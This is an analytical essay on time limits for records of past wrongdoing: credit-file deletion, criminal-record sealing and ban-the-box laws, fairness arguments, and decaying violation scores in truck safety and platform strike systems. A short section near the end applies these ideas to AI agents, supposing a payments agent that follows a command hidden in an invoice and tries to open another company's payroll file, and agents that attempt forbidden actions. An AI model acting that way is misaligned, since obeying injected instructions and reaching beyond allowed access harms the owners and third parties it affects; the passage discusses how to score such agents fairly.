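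Employers also check credit files, so deletion might help people find work. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* compares people whose bankruptcies disappear from their files after seven years with people whose bankruptcies stay for ten. Removal increased borrowing a great deal but had only small effects on employment and earnings. A hidden bankruptcy still predicted trouble with credit but not job performance, so removal takes useful information from lenders but not from employers.

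### Shorter memory in Sweden

Swedish credit bureaus used to delete a default at the end of the third calendar year after it happened. A default in January stayed on file for almost four years, and one in December for just over three. In October 2003 the rule became exactly three years, down from an average of three and a half. Two people who had defaulted in similar circumstances could therefore have a record for different lengths of time, depending on when they defaulted.

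Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, studied how banks and borrowers responded when defaults were removed from credit records sooner. Banks tightened their lending standards, and people whose defaults disappeared sooner defaulted again more often. Those borrowers still had more access to credit, and total defaults did not rise, so Bos and Nakamura could not rule out that the shorter period was better. The 2013 version of the paper reported the opposite result on access, that keeping defaults on record longer gave people more credit, so the finding on access deserves less confidence than the one on repeat defaults. The earlier version also found that fewer than 27 percent of people defaulted again within two years of removal, and that most people whose defaults were removed had either never been very risky or had become more careful.

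In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman used the same rule change to study jobs. One more year with a default on file cost people about $1,000 in wages, four times as much as it cost them in credit. The American effects on earnings were small by contrast, but the Swedish sample consisted of people on the edge of the formal job and loan markets, who may have had less to offer an employer put off by a credit file.

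### Who paid for Chile's deletion

In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, by Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, examines how this affected everyone else. It estimates each borrower's risk of default from the full files, then again without the deleted records.

After the deletion, lenders could no longer tell defaulters from people who had never defaulted, so defaulters looked safer and the others looked riskier. The change was greatest for poorer people with short borrowing histories. Those who now looked safer borrowed 11.8 percent more, while those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4 percent less. The second group accounted for more of the borrowing, so the total fell by 3.5 percent.

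Part of the harm therefore fell on poor people who had paid their debts. Zimmerman, who worked on the study, argues in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restricting information often hurts the kind of people it was meant to help. The 2017 deletion in the United States had a similar but smaller effect. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from parts of the market where such records were common to parts where they were rare.

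A study that follows only people whose records were deleted, such as Agan and colleagues' study of tax data, can't show whether applicants who never had a record lost jobs as a result.

### Guessing from group membership

The same substitution can happen in hiring. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants in group A have a record, compared with 10 of every 100 in group B. An employer believes that 8 percent of people with records will steal, compared with 2 percent of everyone else, and hires anyone whose estimated risk is below 4 percent. If the employer can see records, it hires the 60 applicants in group A and the 90 in group B who have no record.

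If the law hides the records, the employer can judge an applicant only by the group's average risk, 4.4 percent for group A and 2.6 percent for group B. It then rejects everyone in group A, including the 60 with clean records, and accepts everyone in group B, including the 10 with convictions. It is illegal for employers to do this by race, but an applicant's name or address can reveal their race, and the employer may not notice that race is driving its choice.

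The main test has come from fair-chance laws that delay questions about criminal records, often called "ban the box" laws after the tick box on application forms. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 invented online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect, using names that suggested a Black or a white applicant. Among employers that had used the box, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants before the law and 43 percent more afterwards.

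Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used a national survey to compare actual employment in places that had adopted ban-the-box laws with places that had not. Employment among young Black men without college degrees fell by 3.4 percentage points where the laws were adopted. Arnold Ventures' *Second Chance Hiring* (2026), a summary for policymakers, concludes from such work that employers who can't ask about records appear to guess who has one from what they can see, such as race.

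In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser corrected errors in the list of laws that Doleac and Hansen used. The result from the original survey hardly changed, but in a much larger survey the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The fall in employment is therefore uncertain. These corrections do not affect the callback experiment, but that experiment could not show whom the employers eventually hired.

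Emsellem and Avery (2016), in *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, accept that employers may discriminate when they can't ask about criminal records, but argue for enforcing anti-discrimination law rather than restoring the question to job applications. Their argument is strongest where enforcement is practical, as with a large employer whose hiring figures an agency can inspect. There is also some evidence that ban-the-box laws help people with convictions. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws raised their chance of a public-sector job by about 30 percent, with no signs of discrimination against young Black men. Rose (2021) found that a Seattle law that also covered private employers had negligible effects on people with records. Public employers may follow the spirit of such a law more closely, and their hiring rules leave less room for guessing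 about an applicant's record.

Giving employers more information can keep them from guessing. Arnold Ventures cites an experiment in Ohio in which a court certificate of rehabilitation almost eliminated the callback penalty for a record. It also cites evidence that employers were more willing to hire people with records when offered $5,000 of insurance against crime by the worker. Both approaches address employers' fear directly, but neither has been tested at the scale of the sealing laws.

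### Why a market may need to forget

Deleting some records can make some markets work better, even though Chile's experience might suggest that deletion always has a downside. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show this in *Memory and Markets* with a model in which sellers' quality changes over time and buyers leave reviews. If every record is kept, nobody will deal with a seller who has a bad one, and without new dealings that seller can never earn a better one.

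Suppose a market has 1,000 sellers. Each month, 7 percent of the good ones turn bad and 3 percent of the bad ones turn good, which leaves about 300 good sellers at any time. Buyers deal with a seller only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that the seller is good, and every sale produces an honest review.

If the site keeps every review, buyers buy only from sellers whose last review was good, since 93 percent of those are still good a month later. Each of these sellers eventually turns bad and gets a bad review. The chance that the seller has improved since then rises with time, but only towards 30 percent, so no buyer returns. In the end nobody trades, even though 300 of the sellers are good.

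Now suppose that the site erases good reviews at once and bad reviews after a fixed time. Buyers see a pool of sellers with no reviews, which mixes sellers who did well last month with sellers whose bad review has expired. The good ones raise the average enough to make the pool worth trying:

| Months a bad review keeps a seller out | Sellers in the pool | Good sales a month | Bad sales a month |
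|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyers stay away, since only 45% are good | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 519 | 279 | 240 |
| 9 | 296 | 218 | 78 |
| 23 | 177 | 141 | 36 |
| Forever | 0 in the long run | 0 | 0 |

If the gain from a good sale equals the loss from a bad one, nine months is the best choice here. Deleting records sooner lets too many bad sellers back in, while keeping them longer shuts out too many who have improved. The full model gives the same pattern, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that welfare is highest when positive records are kept briefly and negative ones are kept for a long but limited time.

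Erasing good reviews keeps this market open. If good sellers kept their reviews, the pool of sellers without reviews would contain only those whose bad reviews had expired, and fewer than 30 percent of them would be good. But erasing good reviews also takes away good sellers' reputational advantage, as happened to Chile's reliable borrowers.

The result holds only if the average seller is bad enough to put buyers off, quality changes, and new information comes only from new dealings. If most sellers were good, buyers would try a stranger anyway, and deletion would only hide useful information. People with old convictions usually don't meet the first condition, because after ten clean years most are a low risk, and an employer who sees the record could reasonably hire them. The third condition fits them better, because a person whom nobody hires can't build a work history. This may be why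 an early rejection can do damage that sealing the record seven years later doesn't undo.

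## Fairness to those whose past is scored

Sealing an old conviction does little to raise most people's pay, and hiding a default can reduce the credit available to people who never missed a payment. Many supporters of time limits would still want them, because they think it unfair to hold an old wrong against someone forever. Their opponents also appeal to fairness, on behalf of employers, victims and people who followed the rules.

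### After the sentence

The most familiar argument for forgetting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should suffer more punishment than the offense deserves.
2. The court's sentence is the deserved punishment.
3. Refusing someone a job, a flat or a vote because of the offense punishes them again.
4. These refusals should therefore stop when the sentence ends.

In 2016 an American judge, Frederic Block, acted on this reasoning. Sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison for the defendant, but he gave her a year's probation because her conviction would also bring legal restrictions that "serve no useful function other than to further punish criminal defendants".

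The premise that such refusals are punishment is disputed. Hoskins argues in *Collateral Legal Consequences and Criminal Sentencing* that only some of them are. In this account, punishment must be intended both to burden and to express blame. One test is whether a restriction would still work if nobody minded it. A rule that keeps a convicted embezzler away from other people's money would still protect the money. Taking away offenders' votes would achieve nothing if nobody minded losing them, because defenders of the practice value it as a mark of disapproval.

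A purely protective restriction must be judged by whether the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the burden, not by whether it fits the old offense. *Are Collateral Consequences Deserved* (2025) warns against relying on the legal label, since a restriction can be punitive even if the law does not classify it as punishment. Hoskins sets strict conditions even for protective restrictions, because someone who has served a sentence should regain full standing. The state may add such a restriction only for a compelling safety reason, and only if it works, does more good than harm, and is the mildest measure that would work.

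Under those conditions, a seven-year-old theft might justify closer supervision of the warehouse applicant in her first months, but hardly a refusal.

Hoskins writes about legal restrictions, but most refusals come from private employers and landlords. A reviewer of Hoskins's book *Beyond Punishment* finds it inconsistent that nearly everyone condemns private citizens who punish offenders themselves, while employers, landlords and especially parents probably believe they may act on a criminal record.

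### People who have changed

A decision about someone today should fit the person they are today. People change after their acts are recorded, so an accurate record can lead to an unfair decision. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, draw this argument from Hegel and Arendt. Hegel described a "hard heart", a judge who treats a deed as the whole truth about the person who did it. Arendt argued that because nobody can undo an act, a single act could govern the rest of a person's life if it were never forgiven.

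Fenwick and colleagues think that AI scores combine the two dangers. A "high risk" label becomes a description of the person, and every system that reads it can refuse them again. Refusals that keep someone out of work and housing may help cause the crime the score predicted.

An institution can't see whether someone has changed, and past conduct is among the best evidence it has. If it treated everyone as reformed, it would be wrong about some of them, and other people would be harmed as a result. Fenwick and colleagues therefore propose guaranteeing reconsideration, but not a particular result. Under their proposal, older records should weigh less, people should be able to ask for a new assessment even when the record is accurate, labels such as "high risk" should expire unless someone recalculates them, and some decisions should stop using old records altogether. The institution would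 have to explain why an old event still matters.

They also accept the objection that a computer model is easier to inspect and correct than a parole board, but argue that this supports their own case, because an engineer can make a classification expire on a set date, while nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers.

The argument also covers people who were low-risk all along. Many people with long clean periods belong to this group, because higher-risk people tend to misbehave again sooner. The low-risk people were mislabeled from the start, so their claim to have the label removed is at least as strong as that of people who changed.

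### Room to start again

Forgetting used to be the default, because storing and finding paper records took effort. In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues that cheap digital storage has made remembering the default. Institutions that hold lasting records gain power over the people in them, and people who expect any lapse to follow them for decades will censor themselves. He concludes that users should have to set an expiry date for each item when they save it.

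Blanchette and Johnson, in *Data retention and the panoptic society*, argue that forgetting benefits society as well as the person forgotten, because a democracy needs citizens who dare to act. They also have a tactical reason for this argument, since privacy usually loses when lawmakers weigh one person's wish against the needs of the police or business. They doubt that American bankruptcy law, which lets people start again, would exist if it did not also help creditors collect what they could in an orderly way.

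They also report that the credit bureau Equifax got round a time limit by adding a note to some reports saying that the law prevented it from giving older information about a former job. Equifax did this only when it believed it held unfavorable information, so the note revealed to the employer what the law was meant to hide. A judge at the Federal Trade Commission found that this broke the law.

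Blanchette and Johnson accept the main counterargument, that people who never have to answer for their past won't learn responsibility. A theft concerns the shop as well as the thief, so it was never entirely private. The case for privacy is therefore weakest for proven offenses against others, and stronger for allegations, small debts and data that nobody collected as evidence.

Digital memory is also less perfect than Mayer-Schönberger assumes. In a review of his book, Blanchette points out that disks fail and that files become unreadable as formats change. This does little to help people with records, because a database can lose the outcome of a case but keep the accusation. *Racial equity in eligibility for a clean slate* (Mooney, Skog and Lerman, 2022) found that 35 percent of the arrests in its California data had no recorded outcome.

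### What the police recorded

Two people who behave alike can have different records if the police watch one more closely or treat that person more strictly. This is an argument for trusting the record less.

Speeding is a good test, because phones can measure how fast people really drive. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses 19 million location readings from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offenses did not explain the gap. (The university's summary, Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), gives only the top of each range.)

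Rules with a threshold can magnify such a gap. Suppose two people drive the same way, but one has a 20 percent chance of a ticket each year and the other has a 26 percent chance. An insurer that refuses anyone who got tickets in at least two of the last three years will refuse the first driver 10 percent of the time and the second 17 percent.

However, this is a better argument for correcting records than for forgetting them. A time limit still counts the newest tickets in full, and they are as biased as the old ones were. It mainly helps by stopping a biased record from leading to more records for years afterwards. Mooney and colleagues describe how that happens in California, where people on formal probation give up their protection against warrantless searches. The police are therefore more likely to catch them breaking the rules of probation, which makes the old conviction harder to clear.

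### Race and time since arrest

Blumstein and Nakamura examined how the gap between Black and white people changes over a clean period. They followed 16,924 white and 6,817 Black people first arrested in New York in 1980. In the state as a whole, the number of arrests per person was about four times as high for Black people as for white people. Among people who already had an arrest, the gap in the risk of another was about half as large:

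| Years since first arrest, with no new one | First arrest for violence | First arrest for property crime | First arrest for drugs | All first arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 to 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 15 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 to 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Each figure is the risk of a new arrest for Black people divided by the risk for white people. Blumstein and Nakamura expected a smaller gap here because the people in the sample had all been arrested before and so were more alike than the general population. They attribute part of the remaining gap to drug policing during the crack years. When they leave out new drug arrests, the ratio approaches 1 sooner, especially for people first arrested for property crimes.

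The fourfold figure counts arrests, not people, so someone arrested five times counts five times. The gap in the share of people ever arrested may be much smaller. Granik and Kulow quote an estimate that nearly half of Black men and almost 40 percent of white men are arrested by age 23. The gap is wider for convictions. Mooney and colleagues estimate that 22 percent of Black men and about 7 percent of white men in California have a conviction on record, a ratio of about three.

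Blumstein and Nakamura also overstate how far the gap closes. They say the ratio approaches 1 after about fifteen years, but their own figure for that period is 1.5. They conclude that Black and white people who stay clean for ten years have about the same chance of ever being arrested again. They base this on the finding that, after a first arrest for violence, 9 percent of the Black group and 10 percent of the white group had their next arrest between years 10 and 25. But those are shares of the whole group, including people rearrested within ten years. Only 39 percent of the Black group was still clean after ten years, compared with 62 percent of the white group. Among those still clean, the chance of a new arrest was 23 percent for Black people and 16 percent for white people.

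Even if the current risks were exactly equal, a permanent record would not affect the groups equally. Suppose that an employer accepts any applicant whose yearly risk of a violation is 4 percent or less, and that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No record (2 percent risk) | 760 | 920 |
| Record more than 12 years old (3 percent risk) | 180 | 60 |
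| Newer record (10 percent risk) | 60 | 20 |
| Refused if records count forever | 240 | 80 |
| Refused if records lapse after 12 years | 60 | 20 |

The permanent rule treats any two people with old records alike, but it refuses 180 people in group A and 60 in group B whose risk the employer would otherwise accept. Letting records lapse cuts the gap in refusal rates from 16 percentage points to 4, though group A's rate is still three times group B's.

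Clearing records can help some groups more than others. Mooney and colleagues found that 21.2 percent of white people with convictions in California qualified to have all of them cleared automatically, compared with 14.9 percent of Black people. The main reason for the gap was that a prison sentence usually ruled people out. A person convicted of robbery could qualify if sentenced to probation but not if sentenced to prison.

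Mooney and colleagues then modeled two changes: clearing convictions after seven years, and automatically clearing those that had needed a judge's approval. Together these would cut the share of Black men with a conviction on record from 22 to 9 percent, and the share of white men from about 7 to about 2 percent. The drop would be larger for Black men in percentage points, but the ratio of their share to white men's would rise from about three to more than four. These figures describe the law as it then stood, and the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Racial disparity in clean slate record clearing* reported that a bill responding to the findings was awaiting the governor's signature.

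### Claims on the other side

People who bear a risk are entitled to know about it. An old violation can reveal a risk, so hiding it from an employer, or from the families whose relatives a care worker looks after, deceives them. This argument is strong while the record is still an important sign of risk. But it would also require applicants to disclose every other fact that predicts trouble, such as being 18. The duty to disclose has to stop at some level of risk, and many old records indicate less risk than employers already accept from young people.

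Victims also have an interest in the record because it publicly acknowledges that someone wronged them, and a state that erases it seems to forgive on their behalf. Fenwick and colleagues agree that victims have a legitimate interest in preserving serious criminal histories, and add that nobody should use talk of forgiveness to keep victims quiet. They answer that a court archive can keep the conviction permanently while an employer loses the right to act on it. This preserves the acknowledgment, but doesn't satisfy a victim who believes the offender should keep facing consequences.

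People with no record can complain that they kept the rules and get nothing for it once everyone else's violations disappear. Some may even lose out, because some employers who can't see records appear to guess from race who has one. But someone with a clean past still benefits from years of steady work, which sealing doesn't give to anyone else. And some people have no record only because nobody caught them, as the Florida drivers show. The complaint is more convincing against quick deletion than against deletion after ten years, when people with and without a record differ little in risk.

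### One date for everyone, or a separate estimate

A fair system could let all records of the same kind expire after a fixed time, or it could estimate each person's present risk. Under a seven-year rule, the warehouse applicant knows when her conviction will stop counting. The employer can explain a refusal in one sentence, and she can appeal only if the employer has the wrong date or the wrong person. But the rule treats a 45-year-old first offender the same as a 20-year-old with several convictions.

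An estimate can tell those two apart, and may clear the older one years earlier. But it describes a group rather than one person. A 3 percent estimate means that about 3 in 100 people with similar data had a new arrest. If engineers train the model on arrests, it will also learn the effects of drug policing. Two people with the same conviction and the same clean period could then wait different lengths of time because of where they live, even if the model isn't given their race.

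*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a way to decide when a general pattern is a good enough basis for a decision about a particular person. The decision-maker first considers how much each possible outcome would harm the person. The greater the harm, the more closely the evidence must fit that person and the more certain the prediction must be. Refusing someone a job would therefore require much better evidence than asking for an extra reference.

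Explanations and appeals matter more when a decision rests on an estimate, because the applicant can't work out the result herself. She needs to know which facts counted against her and what would change the answer. Fenwick and colleagues want people to be able to ask, even when a record is accurate, "Is it still fair to make this judgment now?" But appeals favor people with time, money and confidence. In California, advocates advise people asking a judge to clear a conviction to appear in person with proof of work and community ties. Mooney and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of eligible people applied when the state reduced some drug and property offenses and legalized marijuana.

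The two methods work better together if the fixed date sets the longest possible wait and an estimate can only shorten it. People then benefit without having to apply, and a biased or mistaken estimate can't make a record count past that date. However, some high-risk people will pass the check once the date arrives, so the most dangerous offenses need to be on a published list of exceptions.

### Which arguments apply to AI agents

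Two reasons for counting an AI agent's old violations apply whether or not the agent can feel anything. Its record helps to predict what it will do, and the prospect of losing permissions gives its owner a reason to fix the agent.

Arguments from desert and privacy apply only to those who have interests. Someone can have been punished enough only if punishment can be bad for them, and privacy protects people who have something to lose when others watch. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have such interests, and about what would count as evidence. If the payments agent has none, holding last week's refusal against it forever does it no wrong. If it has some, it may have a claim to a second chance, though nobody has worked out what a fair one would be.

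The argument about policing concerns accuracy, so it holds whatever the answer to that question. Suppose two identical agents each attempt a forbidden action once in every 1,000 actions. One company records every attempt, and the other records one in five. After 5,000 actions, the first agent has about five violations on record and the second has about one. A shared trust score would favor the second agent and reward its owner for poor monitoring. A fair comparison has to account for how closely each company monitors its agent.

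The agent's owner or developer also has a claim to fair treatment. If a low score stops the payments agent from sending money, its owner may miss a deadline and lose a supplier. The owner should be able to learn the reason for the block, show that the agent was following a command hidden in an invoice, and have the score reconsidered once the weakness is fixed. A firm does not grow up as a person does, so its case for a fresh start is weaker than the warehouse applicant's, but a penalty that lasts long after the repair is still out of proportion to the fault. The company whose payroll file the agent tried to open also has a claim, and may reasonably want the log kept.

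Some agents act for a single person. If a disabled man relies on an agent to order his groceries and book his travel, a low score for the agent shuts him out of shops and trains. The score is then, in practice, a record about him, and the arguments about punishment, change and privacy fully apply to it.

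## Scoring rules that reduce the weight of old violations

Formulas that reduce the weight of old violations can sound alike but give the same firm very different scores. Suppose a roadside inspector catches a small haulage company breaking the limits on driving hours at its first inspection. For the next two years, inspectors stop one of its trucks every month and find nothing wrong. A customer looking for a carrier then uses software to turn this record into a score.

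### One violation under six formulas

A fixed window counts a violation in full for, say, 24 months and then ignores it. This is accurate only if the violation predicts future violations equally well throughout the window. A firm can also plan around the cutoff, for example by bidding for a contract the day after the violation stops counting.

Stepped weights replace one large drop with several smaller ones. For example, a violation might count three times for the first six months, twice until month 12 and once until month 24. If it starts at 100 points, it falls to 67 after six months, 33 after 12 months and zero after 24 months.

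Exponential decay based on elapsed time uses the half-life formula, *W* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *W* is the violation's original weight, *t* is the time since it occurred, and *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of nine months, the violation loses about 7 percent of its remaining weight every month. The weight declines gradually but never quite reaches zero. The software needs to store only the last total and its date, because it can reduce that total for the time elapsed and then add any new points. A firm that committed a 100-point violation every month would see its total level off at about 1,350.

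A moving average ignores the calendar and updates the score at each event:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × *x*,

where *x* is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean inspection. After *n* clean inspections, the violation has (1 − α)^*n* of its original effect. With α at 0.1, it takes 22 clean inspections to cut the effect to a tenth, whether they take two years or a week. A firm that can arrange plenty of easy inspections will therefore clear its name quickly.

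The Beta reputation model, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for rating traders in electronic commerce, counts good and bad events separately. If *r* is the number of clean inspections and *s* the number of violations, then

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer scores 0.5, and one violation lowers that to 0.33. For a firm with 100 clean inspections, one violation lowers the score only from 0.990 to 0.981. To reduce the weight of old results, the designer multiplies the counts of clean results and violations by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new result. The designer can also apply the factor once a month.

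Forgetting also erases good conduct. With λ at 0.9 a month and one inspection a month, *r* can't exceed 10, so even a firm with no violations can't score above 0.917. A firm that stops operating drifts back to 0.5, which implies that inspectors would find a violation half the time. If only 4 percent of inspections find a violation, the designer can replace the 1 in the numerator with 1.92, so that newcomers start at 0.96.

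A fitted hazard model uses other firms' outcomes to set the weight of an old violation. The weight is proportional to how much the violation still raises the chance of a new one, compared with firms that have no record. In the invented data at the end of this section, that extra risk halves about every eight clean inspections.

The table gives the violation's effect on the score as a percentage of its effect on the first day. The last column is for a firm that parked its trucks after the violation and has had no inspections since.

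| Formula | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months | 25 months | 18 months, trucks parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 24 months | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Steps of 3, 2 and 1 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Clock decay, half-life 9 months | 79 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 73 | 39 | 15 | 7 | 100 |
| Beta model, λ = 0.9 a month | 63 | 24 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Hazard model, half-life 8 inspections | 77 | 46 | 21 | 11 | 100 |

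The formulas differ most in how they treat a firm whose trucks are parked. Clock decay and stepped weights reduce the weight of its old violation as time passes, while the moving average and the hazard model leave the weight unchanged indefinitely. If the record matters only as evidence, the weight should stay the same, since parked trucks provide no new evidence. But time can also bring real change, as when the manager who falsified the logbooks retires. A hazard model can include both time and inspections, and fitting it to data gives an estimate of how much each one matters.

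### The American truck-safety score

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency for truck and bus safety, gives recent violations more weight when it decides which firms to warn or investigate. Under its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), each violation that inspectors find at the roadside has a severity from 1 to 10. FMCSA multiplies the severity by 3 for the first six months, by 2 for the next six months, and by 1 for the following year, then stops counting the violation.

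What FMCSA then divides by makes a large difference. For unsafe driving, it divides a firm's total by the number of trucks, adjusted for mileage. A violation of severity 7 therefore adds 21 to the total at first, then 14, then 7, whatever the firm does. For driving hours, FMCSA divides by the firm's inspections, and gives those the same time weights:

measure = sum of (severity × time weight) for all violations / sum of time weights for all inspections.

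Suppose a firm had ten inspections last month, and one found a false logbook, with severity 7. Its measure is (7 × 3) / (10 × 3), or 0.7. If it has no more inspections for a year and a half, the measure is (7 × 1) / (10 × 1), which is still 0.7 because the time weights cancel out. If the firm has ten new clean inspections in the last six months of that period, its measure falls to 7 / (10 + 30), or 0.175. A speeding violation therefore counts for less as time passes, while a logbook violation counts for less only if the firm has newer clean inspections.

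FMCSA then ranks each firm against others with a similar number of inspections or violations. For most carriers, a rank at or above the 65th percentile in either category can lead to a warning letter or an investigation. Only firms with violations in at least three inspections get a rank, so the haulage company with one violation would not be ranked.

A firm can also rank worse after passing an inspection, because the additional inspection may move it into a group of more frequently inspected firms. FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) found that one firm's rank worsened by almost 36 percentiles in a month when its measure had improved. In the same month, 1,019 ranks worsened by more than one percentile in this way. A revised method, which blends the rankings of neighboring groups, would have cut that number to 224.

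FMCSA's evidence for the current score is that firms flagged in at least one category later had a crash rate 79 percent higher than active firms flagged in none. This suggests that the score as a whole picks out riskier firms, but it doesn't show that 3, 2 and 1 are the right weights. But GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) that firms break most of the rules too rarely for a violation to predict an individual firm's crashes, and that most firms have too few trucks and inspections for a reliable score. Many of the firms FMCSA identified as high-risk had no crash afterwards.

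FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) adopts a revised method for ranking firms on safety, which the agency plans to introduce by September 30, 2027. The method will replace the ten-point scale for the severity of violations with a score of 1 or 2. In most categories, it will rank a firm only if inspectors have found a violation there in the past 12 months, but it will still count a ranked firm's two-year record.

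FMCSA tested this change on data from 2018. It would have dropped 1,081 flagged firms, which had 4.36 crashes per 100 vehicles over the next two years, compared with 5.00 nationally. This is weak evidence that year-old violations no longer signal extra risk. The current method already drops most firms whose latest inspection was clean, so these were largely firms that nobody had inspected for a year. Two years later, 60 percent of them were inactive or no longer operating across state lines, so their crash rate may have been low partly because many had stopped running trucks.

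Two safety groups, the Truck Safety Coalition and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that the new rule leaves out firms that have had no inspection in a year. FMCSA replied that it has a separate tool that encourages officers to stop trucks from firms with little recent inspection history. That is a good answer, since fresh evidence is worth more than an old violation. The American Trucking Associations objected that scores often reflect where a firm drives rather than how safely it drives, because some states inspect and cite trucks more than others. FMCSA tested an adjustment for this and concluded that it would not help identify high-risk firms.

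Firms flagged under the full revised method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 7.08 under the current one. Most of the gain came from raising the thresholds in two categories that are only weakly linked to crashes. Both methods use weights of 3, 2 and 1, so comparing them doesn't test those weights. Precise weights may not matter much. When FMCSA gave every violation the same severity, flagged firms had 6.71 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 6.95 when it grouped similar violations and gave the serious ones double weight.

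### Strikes that expire

Each strike YouTube issues for breaking its content rules expires after 90 days, regardless of how often the creator posts. The first breach usually brings only a warning. According to YouTube, the next brings a strike and a one-week posting ban, a second strike within 90 days brings a two-week ban, and a third in the same 90 days can get the channel removed.

A short window is easy to exploit. A creator who broke the rules every 46 days would commit about eight violations a year but never have three active strikes. YouTube addresses this by reserving the right to terminate channels for repeated violations.

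Until 2023, a YouTube warning lasted for the life of the channel, even though strikes, a harsher penalty, expired after 90 days. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* announced that creators can now take a short course and have the warning removed if they don't break the same rule again for 90 days. YouTube reports that more than 80 percent of creators who get a warning never break the rules again. An earlier post, *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, reported that 94 percent of those who get a first strike never get a second.

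Both figures support leniency towards first offenders, but they may include creators who stopped posting. They also don't show when repeat offenders broke the rules again, so they can't show whether 90 days is too short.

Until October 2025, creators whose channels YouTube had terminated could appeal, but if they lost, the ban was for life. YouTube then began a pilot that lets some of them request a new channel one year after termination. Creators terminated for copyright infringement can't apply. Approved creators start without their old subscribers but can upload any old videos that follow the rules. When YouTube reviews a request, it still considers how severe or persistent the old violations were and whether the creator may continue to harm others, on the platform or elsewhere.

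Strikes on Facebook and Instagram expire after one year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Meta also gives no strike for most violations if the content is more than 90 days old when Meta acts, or for severe violations if it is more than four years old. A user can therefore avoid a strike if Meta is slow to notice the violation.

Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets a warning for the first strike and limits on particular features for two to six strikes. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), Meta says it now keeps more severe penalties for the seventh strike onwards. It attributes this milder approach to its own analysis and to feedback from civil rights auditors and the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation.

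The reform is based on an estimate, reported by Silicon Republic, that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes do not break the rules again in the next 60 days. More than a fifth do, and if that risk stayed constant, about three quarters would break the rules again within a year. The risk probably falls, as it does for blocked Wikipedia editors, so the true share is likely lower. But a 60-day figure can't show whether users are back to normal after a year, when their strikes expire. To judge that, Meta would need their rate at that point and the rate for users who have no strikes.

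Users can also remove a first strike early by completing a brief exercise. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that millions of strikes have been removed this way. According to The Washington Times (2024), users can repeat the exercise after a year with no other offenses, and Meta found that those who completed it were less likely to break the rules again. Some of that difference may arise because users who complete the exercise were already less likely to reoffend.

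### A hazard model for hiring

Employers often judge criminal records case by case. According to Bushway, such judgments are usually worse than decisions based on statistical rules. Chase and colleagues set out to build a rule of this kind for job candidates, using a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics. The model has two parts:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

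The baseline hazard, *h*₀(*t*), describes how a reference person's risk changes over time. Each *x* is a fact about the candidate, such as age or number of convictions, and each β sets how much that fact multiplies the risk. Suppose the reference person has a 4 percent chance of a new conviction in the next three years after seven clean years. If the warehouse applicant's age multiplies her risk by 0.7, her chance is about 2.8 percent. A second conviction that multiplied her risk by 1.6 would raise it to about 4.5 percent.

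In a plain Cox model, earlier convictions multiply a person's risk by the same amount after one clean year as after twenty. But in the North Carolina records, people who began at very different risks ended up at similar ones, which suggests that the effect of earlier convictions shrinks with time. Unless its builders allow for this, the model would overestimate the risk of someone with many old convictions and a long clean period.

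Chase and colleagues report that their model outperforms some existing approaches to judging candidates' records, but that fairness and usability in practice remain problems.

The fairness problem persists even if the predicted risks are accurate. Suppose a model sorts people into a low-risk group, in which 5 percent reoffend, and a high-risk group, in which 20 percent do, and these rates hold for both Black and white candidates. If 40 percent of Black candidates and 10 percent of white candidates fall into the high-risk group, an employer who rejects that group turns away 36 percent of the Black candidates who would not have reoffended and 9 percent of the white ones. Better data can't remove that gap while the recorded reoffending rates of Black and white candidates differ.

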